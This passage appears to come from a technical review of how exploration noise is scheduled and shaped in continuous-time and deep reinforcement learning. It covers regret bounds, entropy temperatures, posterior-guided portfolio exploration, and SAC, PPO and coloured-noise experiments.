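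The penalty also slows changes in the gain. Each new gain is a weighted average of the previous gain and the certainty-equivalent gain for the latest estimate, with a weight of at most 1/m on the latter. The agent therefore plays an average of all the certainty-equivalent gains it has computed, each weighted by the precision that its episode added. In the example, the gains from the first hundred episodes still carry about a quarter of the weight after 10,000 episodes, although they came from much worse estimates.

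This memory makes the regret proof harder, because the loss in each episode depends on every earlier estimate. Szpruch and colleagues obtain a regret bound of order √N (ln N)(ln ln N) for this problem, slightly worse than with the bonus. The penalty may still be useful where one bad estimate could produce a dangerous gain, because a single update can't move the policy far.

### Learning the noise level from data

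A preset schedule doesn't correct for a poor starting level. Huang and Zhou, in *Data-Driven Exploration*, object that such schedules need extensive tuning, that regret bounds don't account for this tuning, and that one that starts too low can only go lower.

They work with the problem from the section on continuous time. It has one state variable, no cost on the action, and a volatility that depends on both the state and the action. Huang, Jia and Zhou (2024), in *Sublinear Regret for a Class of Continuous-Time Linear-Quadratic Reinforcement Learning Problems*, had already solved it without estimating the system's coefficients. That method uses a preset noise schedule and has regret of order N^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

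The newer method keeps the approach but makes both the temperature and the variance depend on data. The agent learns a critic, which is a value function whose curvature in the state is k(t), and an actor, which is a Gaussian policy. For a single action and episodes of length 1, the rules are as follows.

- The temperature is τ_n = c k̄/b_n, where k̄ is the average of k(t) over the episode, c is a constant and b_n grows as n^(1/4).
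- The variance s² follows a policy-gradient step of size a_n, which shrinks as n^(−3/4). On average, the step changes the variance by ½ a_n s² (τ_n − k̄D²s²).

The variance rises when it is below τ_n/(k̄D²) and falls when it is above. Substituting the temperature rule into this target gives c/(b_n D²), so the critic's curvature cancels. The target is therefore a preset sequence of order n^(−1/4) divided by D², where D measures how strongly the action moves the volatility. The agent learns D² implicitly through its updates, and the variance moves toward the target from any starting point. A floor of 1/b_n keeps the variance from shrinking too early, and c must be large enough to put the target above the floor. Choosing c therefore requires some idea of how large D can be.

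Huang and Zhou prove that the temperature and the variance converge to zero with probability one, and that the gain converges to the optimal gain. If the initial state is nonzero, the mean squared errors of the variance and the gain are both of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithms. If it is zero, the gain's error falls only as n^(−1/4). This system has no outside shocks, so a state that starts at zero stays there unless the agent's own noise moves it, and the agent learns less as that noise shrinks. The regret is of order N^(3/4) in both cases. The preset schedule has regret of the same order, but its analysis covered only a nonzero initial state.

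### Why the model-free rate is slower

The exponent 3/4 comes from the noise variance, which falls as n^(−1/4). This variance worsens performance in episode n by an amount of the same order, and these losses add up to order N^(3/4) over N episodes.

The gradient method can't easily reduce the noise faster. Without an entropy bonus, the average step would be −½ a_n k̄D²s⁴, so the inverse variance would grow by ½ a_n k̄D² in each episode. With a_n = n^(−3/4), these increments add up to order n^(1/4), so the variance would fall only as n^(−1/4). Larger steps would reduce the variance faster, but they would also average out less of the error in the gradient estimates, and that error grows as the noise shrinks.

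The gap between N^(3/4) and √N probably isn't inherent in learning without a model. If the variance follows a preset n^(−1/2) schedule and the step size for the gain is proportional to 1/n, then in an idealised update with one parameter and a linear gradient, the squared error of the gain also falls as n^(−1/2), and both costs add up to √N. But this works only if the constant in the step size exceeds a threshold that depends on the curvature of the unknown cost. Steps of order n^(−3/4) converge without knowledge of the curvature, though more slowly. Huang and Zhou leave open whether adaptive exploration can improve the theoretical bound.

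### What the experiments compare

Huang and Zhou ran most of their experiments on a scalar system with all coefficients equal to 1 and an optimal gain of −2. Over 100 runs of 100,000 episodes, the mean squared errors of the variance and the gain had log-log slopes of −0.51 and −0.52, and the regret had a slope of 0.73. All three are close to the theoretical values.

They also ran a model-based method with a preset schedule. The original method estimates the drift and assumes a constant volatility, and earlier work had extended it to estimate C and D as well. In their test, the extended version's gain error had a slope of −0.25 and its regret a slope of 0.84, well above the 0.5 implied by the original method's √N guarantee. That guarantee doesn't cover the extended version, so the result is weak evidence against model-based learning in general.

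The comparison with the preset schedule of Huang and colleagues used 1,000 runs in each of two situations.

| | Starting gain | Starting variance and temperature | Adaptive variance | Preset variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too much noise | −1.8 | 20 | falls quickly | stays higher |
| Too little noise | 0 | 0.02 | rises to nearly 1 | falls further |

The adaptive method had lower regret in both, and the gap was larger when the starting noise was too low. A further test drew A, B, C and D at random between −5 and 5 and the starting noise levels between 0 and 5. Over 10,000 runs, the adaptive method again had clearly lower regret, and the gap grew with the number of episodes. The adaptive method took 4 hours 25 minutes to run, against 4 hours 13 minutes for the preset schedule.

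The average update contains the variance, the temperature and the critic's curvature, but not the gain, so the target variance is the same whether the gain is nearly right or far off. The update therefore doesn't support Huang and Zhou's interpretation of the quick fall in the first situation, that the algorithm learns it needs little exploration because its gain is already close to optimal. The experiments do show that the method corrects a badly chosen starting level, which is useful because nobody knows the right level in advance.

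### Letting the posterior set the noise

Chen, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *A Bayesian oriented exploration and reinforcement learning in continuous-time mean-variance portfolio optimization*, make the noise depend directly on the agent's uncertainty. An investor divides wealth between a stock and a riskless asset, and wants to reach a target average wealth at a fixed date with as little variance as possible. The unknown quantity is the stock's Sharpe ratio ρ, its expected return above the riskless rate divided by its volatility. If the investor knew ρ, the best amount to hold in the stock would be

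u = −(ρ/σ)(X − w),

where X is the current wealth discounted at the riskless rate and w is a constant that the target determines.

The investor's beliefs about ρ are Gaussian with mean m and variance V_post. Observing prices for a time t reduces the variance from V₀ to V₀/(1 + V₀t). Instead of adding noise to u, the investor draws a value of ρ at random and holds the amount that would be best if that value were true. Thompson sampling does the same with draws from the posterior. Chen and colleagues let the investor choose a different distribution q for the draws, but add a penalty for its distance from the posterior:

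λ × J × (relative entropy of q from the posterior),

per unit of time, where J is the expected squared distance of final wealth from w, including future penalties. Multiplying by J makes the optimal q independent of wealth.

Drawing ρ adds Jρ² per unit of time to the cost, plus terms linear in ρ. The argument behind the Gibbs policy then applies with the posterior as the reference. The optimal q is the posterior multiplied by a Gaussian factor, and its precision is 1/V_post + 2/λ. Setting λ = c V_post gives a variance of

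c/(c + 2) × V_post.

With c = 2, the draws have half the posterior variance. If the prior variance is 1 and time is in years, the draws have variance 0.25 after one year and 0.05 after nine. As c grows, their variance approaches that of Thompson sampling. The noise goes to zero as the posterior narrows, whereas an entropy bonus with a fixed temperature would keep the investor's holdings random even if the investor knew ρ exactly.

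The optimal mean of q is a weighted combination of m and the true ρ, which the investor doesn't know. The algorithm therefore replaces ρ with a parameter and trains it by policy gradient on repeated one-year episodes. Chen and colleagues prove that this parameter and the mean of the draws both converge to the true ρ. With the fastest schedules they allow, the learned portfolio's Sharpe ratio approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/n, up to an iterated logarithm. As in the idealised gradient calculation above, this rate requires a step-size constant larger than a threshold that depends on the problem.

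Two features limit how far this method answers the original objection. First, the algorithm resets the posterior variance to V₀/(n+1)^α at the start of episode n, with α chosen in advance, so the noise still follows a fixed schedule between episodes. Second, a small investor sees the stock's return whether or not it holds the stock. Chen and colleagues state that the random trades therefore don't speed up learning about ρ. The noise only generates varied outcomes for the policy-gradient updates.

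### Tests on simulated and real markets

In the simulations, Chen and colleagues trained their method on 20,000 one-year episodes with daily trading, a target return of 40% and c = 2. They compared it with an entropy-regularised policy that uses the same Bayesian filter, and with a rule that re-estimates the market from the latest 100 prices and acts on the estimate. The table gives average Sharpe ratios of final wealth for four of their 28 markets, next to the highest ratio possible with full knowledge, √(exp(ρ²) − 1).

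| Stock's return and volatility | Posterior-guided | Entropy bonus with filter | Latest 100 prices | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, 20% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| 30%, 30% | 1.22 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| 50%, 40% | 1.93 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 1.80 |
| 30%, 20% | 2.83 | 1.53 | 0.03 | 2.47 |

The posterior-guided method is close to the theoretical maximum, and the entropy bonus falls further behind as the stock's Sharpe ratio rises. Some averages exceed the maximum, probably because the ratios come from finite samples that miss rare large losses. The rule based on 100 prices is a weak baseline, since 100 trading days give a standard error of about 1.6 in the estimate of ρ.

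The test on real data used the 235 companies from a list of S&P 500 companies that had complete prices from 1990 to 2024. Training used the data up to 2009 and testing used the following fifteen years, with six baskets of ten stocks and a target return of 15%. The posterior-guided method had an average yearly return of 14.8% with a standard deviation of 12.2%, and the average ratio of the two across baskets was 1.38. The entropy-regularised filter had a ratio of 1.00. Holding the basket had a ratio of 1.09, but grew wealth 19-fold, compared with about 8-fold for the posterior-guided method. The rule based on recent prices went bankrupt in every basket.

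These results leave out transaction costs, which would reduce the returns of a policy that changes its holdings at random every day. The baskets contain only companies that survived for 35 years, and all six cover the same fifteen years. The comparison also lacks an investor who uses the posterior mean without adding noise. Since the noise gives no information about the stock here, that investor is the natural benchmark for whether randomising helped.

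### Annealing the bonus in policy mirror descent

Entropy can also help training when the system is known and needs no exploration. Policy mirror descent improves a policy in many small steps, each with the same penalty on change as the second algorithm of Szpruch and colleagues. Adding an entropy bonus to each step speeds up the search for the best mean action but leaves the final policy too random. Annealing lowers the bonus during training to keep the faster search without the excess randomness.

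*Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* proves that, at a fixed temperature, an idealised, continuous form of entropy-regularised policy training converges exponentially to the regularised optimum for a general class of continuous-time problems. If the temperature is positive, this optimum is still a random policy.

A single decision with cost (u − 1)² shows how annealing changes this. Let training start from the policy N(0, 1), and let z measure training time, the sum of all the step sizes so far. In the limit of small steps, the precision p of the policy follows

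dp/dz = 2 − τp,

and p times the distance of the mean from 1 shrinks at rate τ. Without a bonus, the precision grows as 1 + 2z, and the distance equals 1/(1 + 2z). With a constant τ, the policy forgets its starting point exponentially fast, but the precision stops at 2/τ. With τ = 1/(1 + z), the precision grows as 1 + z and the distance falls as 1/(1 + z)².

| Temperature during training | Distance of the mean at z = 10 | Extra cost at z = 10 | Distance of the mean at z = 100 | Extra cost at z = 100 |
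| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Constant, 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.078 | 0.000002 | 0.050 |
| 1/(1 + z) | 0.008 | 0.091 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

The extra cost is the expected cost of playing the random policy. By this measure, training without a bonus is best here. The annealed schedule takes about twice as long to reach the same cost, and with a constant temperature the extra cost never falls below 0.05. If the agent drops the noise after training and plays the mean, the extra cost is only the square of the distance, and both schedules with a bonus do much better than training without one. An agent should therefore anneal the temperature if it has to play the policy it is training, but can keep it constant if it will play only the mean of a Gaussian policy with a quadratic cost. With other costs the bonus can also shift the mean, so annealing matters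 whether the agent plays the random policy or the mean.

This differs from the gradient flow of Zhu and colleagues, in which the bonus does not affect how fast the gain converges. The two methods measure the size of a policy change differently. Mirror descent uses relative entropy, under which a narrow policy is far from all others, so the mean moves slowly once the noise has shrunk. The bonus counters this by keeping the policy wide for longer.

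### When the noise should fall faster or slower

For an agent that estimates the system, the m^(−1/2) schedule is right only if the agent's own noise is the main source of information about B. In finite-horizon problems, the optimal gain usually changes during the episode, which also helps the agent distinguish A from B. *Logarithmic regret for episodic continuous-time linear-quadratic reinforcement learning* (Basei, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proves a regret of order (ln M)(ln ln M) over M episodes for a least-squares algorithm with continuous observations. A version with discrete observations and piecewise constant actions has a similar bound with an extra term that depends on the time steps. As noted in the section on learning from perturbations, the agent must know in advance that the optimal control explores without added noise.

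In the scalar example, suppose each episode of dx = u dt + dW starts at zero, lasts one unit of time and has no cost on the final state. The optimal gain at time t is −tanh(1 − t), which moves from −0.76 to 0 during the episode. Even without exploration noise, this variation provides information about B at a rate of about 0.016 per episode. Noise with variance 0.5/√m in episode m provides about √N in total over N episodes, which is more than the changing gain provides until about episode 4,000. After a million episodes, the gain has provided about sixteen times as much information as the noise. From then on the agent would do better to drop the noise, since continuing the schedule adds about √N to the regret for information it no longer needs.

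If the same episode ends with a cost of x² on the final state, the optimal gain is −1 throughout. The agent then can't estimate B separately without noise, so it needs the m^(−1/2) schedule. Because the optimal gain depends on the unknown A and B, the agent can't always tell in advance which case it is in. It could instead track its information matrix and add noise only while the hidden direction has too little data.

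The portfolio problem is more extreme, because information arrives at a constant rate whatever the investor does. The error variance falls as 1/t even without exploration noise. Noise that falls as 1/t adds a cost of the same order as the estimation errors, and slower decay would only increase the cost.

Slower decay is better when the system changes over time. Suppose that in the scalar example A and B drift together in the hidden direction, so that the closed loop always looks the same, and that B's variance grows by 0.0001 per unit of time. The agent's old data then become outdated, and if its noise vanishes, it eventually loses track of B without noticing. With constant noise of variance s², the error variance of B settles at 0.01/s, and the cost per unit of time is s² + 0.005/s. This cost is smallest at s² ≈ 0.018, where it is about 0.055. Regret then grows linearly with time, but no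 schedule that goes to zero can keep it lower in the long run.

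## Exploration noise in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the gain K with a neural network that maps states to actions. A second network, the critic, usually estimates the cost-to-go. Because the systems are nonlinear, the agent has no Riccati equation to solve and no formula for the right amount of noise. Most algorithms for continuous actions still explore with Gaussian noise, and they differ mainly in how they set its size.

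### The main recipes

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and twin delayed DDPG (TD3) train a deterministic policy and add noise to its actions only while collecting data. TD3 adds independent Gaussian draws. DDPG adds Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, in which each value is the previous one pulled slightly towards zero, plus a fresh Gaussian draw. The designer picks the scale of the noise, and *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2022) points out that the original descriptions don't mention changing it during training. Both algorithms are off-policy, meaning that the critic can learn from stored transitions whichever policy produced them, so the noise can take almost any form.

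PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is on-policy, meaning it learns only from data produced by its current policy. The policy is a Gaussian whose mean comes from the network. Its standard deviation σ is often one trainable number per action component, the same in every state. The policy gradient that PPO follows exists only if the policy is noisy. Many implementations add a small entropy bonus to keep σ from shrinking.

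Soft actor-critic (SAC) includes the entropy bonus in the whole objective. Its policy network outputs both a mean and a standard deviation for each state, and training moves this policy towards the density proportional to exp(−Q(x,u)/τ), which solves the soft Bellman equation. SAC is off-policy, like DDPG and TD3.

With all four algorithms, researchers usually remove the noise after training and evaluate the mean action. The score then omits the loss that the noise directly causes, which is 2.618 s² per step in the scalar example. That loss was one of the two terms balanced to get the t^(−1/2) schedule, so the schedule doesn't automatically apply here.

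### How soft actor-critic sets its temperature

A fixed temperature has to match the scale of the costs. In the scalar example, multiplying Q and R by ten divides the noise variance by ten, although the task is the same. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, avoid this by fixing the entropy instead. The agent minimises its expected cost subject to the constraint that the policy's average entropy h is at least a target H̄. With a multiplier τ for the constraint, the objective becomes

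expected cost − τ(h − H̄).

For a given τ this is the entropy-regularised objective up to a constant, so the multiplier is the temperature. Its update is a gradient step:

τ ← τ − η(ĥ − H̄),

where η is a step size and ĥ is the average of −ln π(u|x) over a batch of states and freshly sampled actions. If the policy is more random than the target, the temperature falls, and if it is less random, the temperature rises. Many implementations update ln τ, which keeps τ positive. The supporting theory assumes a convex problem, which a neural network doesn't provide, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that the method works in practice.

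The usual target entropy is minus the number of action dimensions, a heuristic that *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) describes. With one action dimension, the target of −1 corresponds to a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.089, or about 4% of an action range from −1 to 1.

The constraint applies to the average entropy over states, so the policy can be more random where the choice of action matters less. In the linear-quadratic problem the optimal noise is the same in every state, so the constraint fixes it. The scalar example would settle at τ ≈ 0.041 and s = 0.089, as if the designer had chosen that noise by hand. Like any constant noise, it would add to the regret at every step, here by about 0.021, however much the agent had learned. Hollenstein and colleagues make the same objection to SAC in general, since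 the agent has to keep the same average entropy whether or not it has found the best policy. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) uses a target entropy that decreases during training.

Haarnoja and colleagues nevertheless found that automatic temperature worked well on every simulated benchmark task without separate tuning, which was its purpose. They also trained a small four-legged robot to walk in about two hours of real time, or 160,000 steps. A three-fingered hand learned to turn a valve in 20 hours from camera images, and in 3 hours when it received the valve's position directly. Earlier work with PPO had needed 7.4 hours for the version without images.

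### Keeping actions within limits

Motors have limits, and a Gaussian doesn't. One solution is to clip the sampled action, which piles probability onto the limits themselves. SAC instead draws u from the Gaussian and plays a = tanh(u), which always lies between −1 and 1. The density of the squashed action is

ln π(a|x) = ln p(u) − Σᵢ ln(1 − tanh² uᵢ),

where p is the Gaussian density and the sum corrects for the squeezing.

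Squashing barely changes a narrow Gaussian centred at zero, but near a limit it compresses the noise. If the mean of u is 2, the slope of tanh there is 0.07, so a standard deviation of 0.3 becomes about 0.02. Squashing also changes the shape of a wide Gaussian. With a mean of zero, the density of a has two peaks once σ exceeds 0.71, and at σ = 2 most actions are close to one of the limits.

The exact soft policy for a quadratic cost-to-go on a bounded range is a Gaussian cut off at the limits, and its mean depends on the temperature. If the best action is at the upper limit of 1, with M = 2.618 and τ = 0.1, only the lower half of the Gaussian remains and the average action is 0.89. The result that the entropy bonus does not change the mean action therefore fails near a limit.

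Implementations of PPO often compute the entropy bonus on the Gaussian before squashing. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice has large effects. The entropy before squashing rises by the same amount as ln σ, so the bonus always pushes towards more noise and never affects the mean. The entropy of the executed action starts to fall once σ exceeds about 0.87 (for a mean of zero), where the actions are almost uniform, and a bonus on this entropy also pulls the mean away from the action limits.

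The experiments used PPO with three versions of the bonus on a simulated leg with 80 muscles and on Dog-Stand, a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions. Each table cell is an average over three training runs, and "near a limit" means within 5% of the action range.

| Task and bonus | Typical σ before squashing | Actions near a limit | Return with noise | Return without noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
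| Leg, entropy before squashing | 2.42 | 71% | 13,829 | 899 |
| Leg, no bonus | 0.50 | 30% | 16,011 | 9,154 |
| Leg, entropy of executed action | 0.56 | 19% | 15,539 | 5,001 |
| Dog, entropy before squashing | 0.85 | 46% | 471 | 496 |
| Dog, no bonus | 0.27 | 24% | 464 | 470 |
| Dog, entropy of executed action | 0.40 | 5% | 594 | 643 |

The last column shows that removing the noise after training slightly improves the dog's performance but makes the leg's far worse, whereas in the linear-quadratic problem it always lowers the cost. Squashing probably explains part of the leg's decline. When u has mean 2.14 and σ = 2.42, typical values for the leg in the first row, the average executed action is about 0.60, while the action without noise is tanh(2.14) = 0.97. At 250 actions per second, the leg responds mostly to the average, as the exploratory dynamics predict. Removing the noise therefore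 gives the muscles much stronger commands than they received during training.

Penalising large means, with no entropy bonus, also kept the dog's actions away from the limits. The dog's return stayed between 465 and 484, so centring the actions doesn't by itself explain the return of 594. With only three runs per condition, the differences in return are suggestive at best.

### When the learned noise disappears

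Without an entropy bonus, PPO tends to reduce its exploration noise because the noise worsens performance. In the scalar example, the slope of the average cost with respect to ln s is 5.236 s², so under plain gradient descent on ln s the variance falls in proportion to 1/k after k updates, regardless of how much the agent has learned. If the agent updates at every step, the summed noise variance S grows only as ln k, so the estimate of b improves very slowly. PPO implementations commonly use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by its recent size, so σ can shrink even faster.

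The leg's policy behaved in this way. He and colleagues measured the gradient on ln σ late in training in one run without a bonus and found that it was still reducing the noise. This agrees with Han and Yang's result that the gradient with respect to the covariance vanishes only at zero noise. Whether the noise shrinks too early depends on the task, since the leg had its highest return without a bonus and the dog with one.

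Designers also control σ in other ways. *SCRIPT* (2026) trains a network to choose the noise scale for a simulated humanoid and keeps it between a floor and a ceiling, so that PPO updates can't shrink it to zero or increase it without bound. A floor on σ prevents collapse but, like a fixed temperature, keeps the agent exploring after it has nothing left to learn. *PrefPoE* (2025) combines the policy with a second network that favours promising actions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the policy's own entropy fell as it usually does under PPO, but the entropy of the combined policy recovered late in training.

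### The 2022 study of scale and decay

Hollenstein and colleagues ran the largest early test of these choices. They trained DDPG, TD3, SAC and a deterministic version of SAC on six simulated tasks. For each algorithm and task, they tried Gaussian and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, five noise scales from 0.1 to 1.7 (with actions scaled to lie between −1 and 1), and three schedules: constant, linear decay to zero, and an S-shaped decay. With 20 random seeds per setting, this came to 14,400 runs. They scored each run by the average return of the noiseless policy over all of training.

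| Task | Best scale | Variance in score due to scale | Due to noise type | Due to schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain-Car | 1.7 | 26.1% | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| Inverted-Pendulum-Swingup | 0.5 | 11.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Reacher | 0.1 | 18.1% | 18.1% | 4.8% |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 66.0% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| Walker2D | 0.1 | 60.7% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.5 | 14.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The noise scale mattered most on every task except Reacher, where the noise type mattered just as much. Neither type was better overall. Each form of decay had a higher average score than constant noise on four of the six tasks and a lower score on one. Decay also reduced the variation between runs on four tasks, while constant noise reduced it on none. Hollenstein and colleagues recommend finding the right scale first and then reducing it during training.

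The importance of scale fits the linear-quadratic theory, in which a tenfold error in the variance multiplies the regret by about five. The largest noise variance in this study is 289 times the smallest.

The scalar example does not explain why decay helps. There, an agent judged only by its noiseless policy should never reduce the noise, because more noise always improves the estimate of b. Yet larger noise scales lowered the score on most tasks. Hollenstein and colleagues suggest that finer exploration around a good trajectory improves it more effectively. In a nonlinear system, unlike a linear one, large perturbations also do harm by taking the agent into states that a good policy never visits, such as when the hopper has fallen over, and the critic uses its capacity to fit them.

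Their schedules also differ from the theoretical ones. Decaying the scale linearly over a fixed budget of T steps reduces the summed variance to a third of what constant noise would give, whatever T is. Starting from s = 0.1 in the scalar example, this noise would add 87 to the regret over 10,000 steps, about the same as the t^(−1/2) schedule. Over a million steps it would add 8,700, about nine times as much as that schedule, unless the designer also lowered the starting scale.

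### Fast control and shaking hardware

Noise drawn independently at each step moves an agent less as the action rate rises, a problem that is mostly not visible in the benchmarks above. Suppose an agent commands the velocity of a point, dx = u dt, and draws fresh noise with s = 1 at each step. After one second, the standard deviation of the displacement is √Δt, which is 0.32 at ten actions per second and 0.10 at a hundred. If a reward lies one unit to the right, the probability that the point is beyond it after one second is 0.08% at the lower rate and about 10⁻²³ at the higher one. If the agent instead holds a single draw for the whole second, the probability is 16%.

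In the linear-quadratic problem, this loss of reach does no harm, because the noise is as informative with short steps and what the agent learns near one state holds everywhere. In a nonlinear system, or when the reward is distant, an agent can't learn about a region it never enters.

Independent noise at a high action rate is also hard on machines. Successive commands differ by about 1.4 times the noise's standard deviation whatever the step length, so the command changes ten times as fast at a hundred actions per second as at ten. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp report that the effects on three real robots included jittery motion, possible motor damage and perturbations that cancelled each other.

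Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris (2026), in *From Ticks to Flows*, keep the noise's reach constant by giving each draw a variance of 1/Δt, the white-noise option from the section on time grids. They do this because, in the exploratory dynamics of Wang and colleagues, the policy's randomness disappears from the state when the system has no disturbance of its own. But at 100 actions per second, each draw would have a standard deviation of 10, which few actuators could follow.

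Short steps also weaken the critic's signal, since all actions have nearly the same cost-to-go when each lasts only a moment. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (Nguyen, 2026) tested SAC, TD3, PPO and TRPO on control tasks with irregular steps, which on one task ranged from a fifth of the normal length to three times it. A version of SAC that learns the rate at which each action changes the future reward did better than all four over 12 seeds. In a stock-trading test, it earned about $21,000 on $100,000 in one quarter, nearly twice as much as the next best method. The method keeps SAC's kind of random policy and changes how the critic learns, so its gains aren't evidence about exploration noise.

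### State-dependent noise

Generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE), the method of Raffin and colleagues, replaces the random draw at each step by a random function of the state:

u = μ(x) + θz(x).

Here z(x) is the output of the policy network's last hidden layer, and θ is a matrix of Gaussian numbers that the agent redraws every n steps. Between redraws, the same state gets the same perturbation, so the motion is smooth. With n = 1, the noise is independent from step to step. With n equal to the episode length, the method resembles an older one that used the state itself instead of z(x).

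With z(x) = x in the scalar example, gSDE sets u = (K + θ)x, where the random gain K + θ changes every n steps. Thompson sampling perturbs the gain in the same way. Over many redraws, small gain perturbations give as much information about b per unit of cost as independent noise. gSDE's advantage must therefore come from features missing from the linear-quadratic problem, such as actuators that can't follow rapid changes.

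Raffin and colleagues trained SAC on four simulated walking and running tasks, with ten runs of a million steps for each kind of noise. They measured roughness by the average squared change between successive actions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across the four tasks, roughness averaged 4.3 for independent noise, 3.2 for gSDE with n = 8, and 2.3 for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise. The mean return was higher with gSDE (n = 8) than with independent noise on three tasks, and lower with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise on all four. They then trained policies directly on a robot neck driven by elastic tendons, a four-legged robot and a radio-controlled car, without a simulator or a filter on the actions. On a test trajectory, the neck's learned controller did about as well as a controller based on a physical model.

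### Coloured noise

Another way to make the noise smoother is to correlate the draws over time. In coloured noise, the power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β. White noise (β = 0) has independent draws, pink noise (β = 1) has moderate correlation, and red noise (β = 2) behaves like Brownian motion. Each draw can still have the same Gaussian distribution, so the colour can change without changing σ.

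*Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) tested off-policy algorithms and found that pink noise did significantly better than white noise and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise over a wide range of tasks. It recommends pink noise as the default. For PPO, *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) found that a colour between white and pink worked best.

On-policy learning probably tolerates less correlation because PPO treats each draw as independent, which biases the gradient. Correlation also changes which policy is best. *Pink Noise LQR* (Hollenstein, Zaric and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a linear-quadratic problem the noise colour doesn't change the expected trajectory of a given linear policy, but does change the expected cost and the best policy, mainly near the goal. In the scalar example, if each draw has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, the best gain while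 the noise is on moves only from −0.618 to −0.63 with s = 0.1. With s = 1 it moves to about −0.98, because the feedback has to counteract noise that keeps pushing in the same direction. An agent that kept this gain after dropping the noise would have an average cost of 1.96, 21% above the optimum. An off-policy agent avoids this error because it learns the effect of each action separately from the process that generated the action.

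López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, tested whether the noise colour should change during training. They trained SAC on four robot manipulation tasks with all 49 combinations of seven starting and seven final colours, plus gSDE, in 6,000 runs. The table compares some of these settings with white noise. Learning speed and final success are in standard deviations of the white-noise runs, and jerk measures how abruptly the commands change.

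| Noise | Learning speed | Final success | Jerk relative to white noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pink | +0.35 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Red | +0.26 | −0.03 | 0.32 |
| White, fading to red | +0.04 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Pink, fading to red | +0.29 | −0.06 | 0.40 |
| gSDE | −0.75 | −0.52 | 0.44 |

The final noise colour made no significant difference to learning on any task, but ending with red instead of white noise cut jerk by 40 to 50%. López and Cruz recommend red noise for this kind of robot learning. Most of the gain in learning speed came from the easiest task, moving the gripper to a target, so the gain is less general than the averages suggest. When the task was to pick up and place a block, 15 of the 48 alternatives to white noise significantly slowed learning. Persistent noise may keep the gripper open or closed for so long that the robot fails to discover a grasp.

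*Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) used a noise colour that rose from 0.7 to 0.9 during training, modelled on the movements of human infants, and found it marginally better than any fixed colour. López and Cruz tested 42 changing schedules, and none differed significantly in learning from the constant colour it started with. Their poor result for gSDE may be partly due to drawing the noise only once per episode, a setting that had a lower mean return than n = 8 on all four tasks tested by Raffin and colleagues. All the runs were in simulation, so the effect on real motors remains a prediction.

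### Where undirected noise fails

When rewards are sparse, as in Mountain-Car, whether an agent learns can depend on the type of exploration noise. A car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill and has to rock back and forth to build up speed. It receives a reward of 100 at the top and a penalty for effort, so an agent that never reaches the top learns to do nothing. Hollenstein and colleagues chose Gaussian noise with scale 0.6 and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise with scale 0.5 because the two gave an untrained agent almost the same return, about −30. DDPG, TD3 and SAC all learned the task with the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, which is correlated over time, but failed with the Gaussian noise, though Gaussian noise did work at a larger scale.

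López and Cruz's robot tasks also had sparse rewards, but white noise reached the same final success as the best alternatives. Their agents used hindsight experience replay, which treats whatever the robot achieved in a failed attempt as if it had been the goal. The agent can then learn even if it never reaches the intended goal, so it depends less on the noise.

More reach, however, still doesn't tell the agent where to look. Iten, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL*, learn a model of the system that also estimates its own uncertainty. In each episode, the agent plans a policy that maximises

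(reward + λ × model uncertainty)/(1 + λ),

summed over the planned trajectory. With λ = 0 it is greedy, and with a very large λ it ignores the reward and only learns the system. The designer can fix λ, lower it linearly to zero, or tune it automatically. The actions need no random noise, because the plan itself leads to poorly understood states.

The scalar example shows why this suits learning better than an entropy bonus. For an action that misses the baseline action by e, the uncertainty about b adds about |e|/√S to the uncertainty of the prediction, while the miss adds 2.618e² to the cost. The best e² is then proportional to 1/S. Since each step adds e² to S, the sum S grows as √t and e² falls as t^(−1/2), even if λ never changes. The agent reaches the best rate of decay without a schedule, because the bonus shrinks as the model improves. (This ignores the uncertainty about a + bK, which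 changes the constant but not the rate.)

Iten and colleagues prove sublinear regret for systems without random disturbances, and their method outperformed the baselines on several continuous-time tasks. The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and the agent has to measure the system more often in later episodes. Neural networks' uncertainty estimates aren't reliable by default, so the designer may have to recalibrate them.

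Uncertainty estimates can also set the amount of exploration noise. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses PPO to fine-tune a robot policy that takes images and language instructions. It compares a fixed noise scale of 0.25, a scale that a small network learns, and a controller that uses an ensemble of five value estimates to pick one of four scales between 0.12 and 0.42 at every step. The controller suppressed the collapse of performance on individual tasks. However, it changes only the amount of noise, so the agent still has to find rare rewards by chance.
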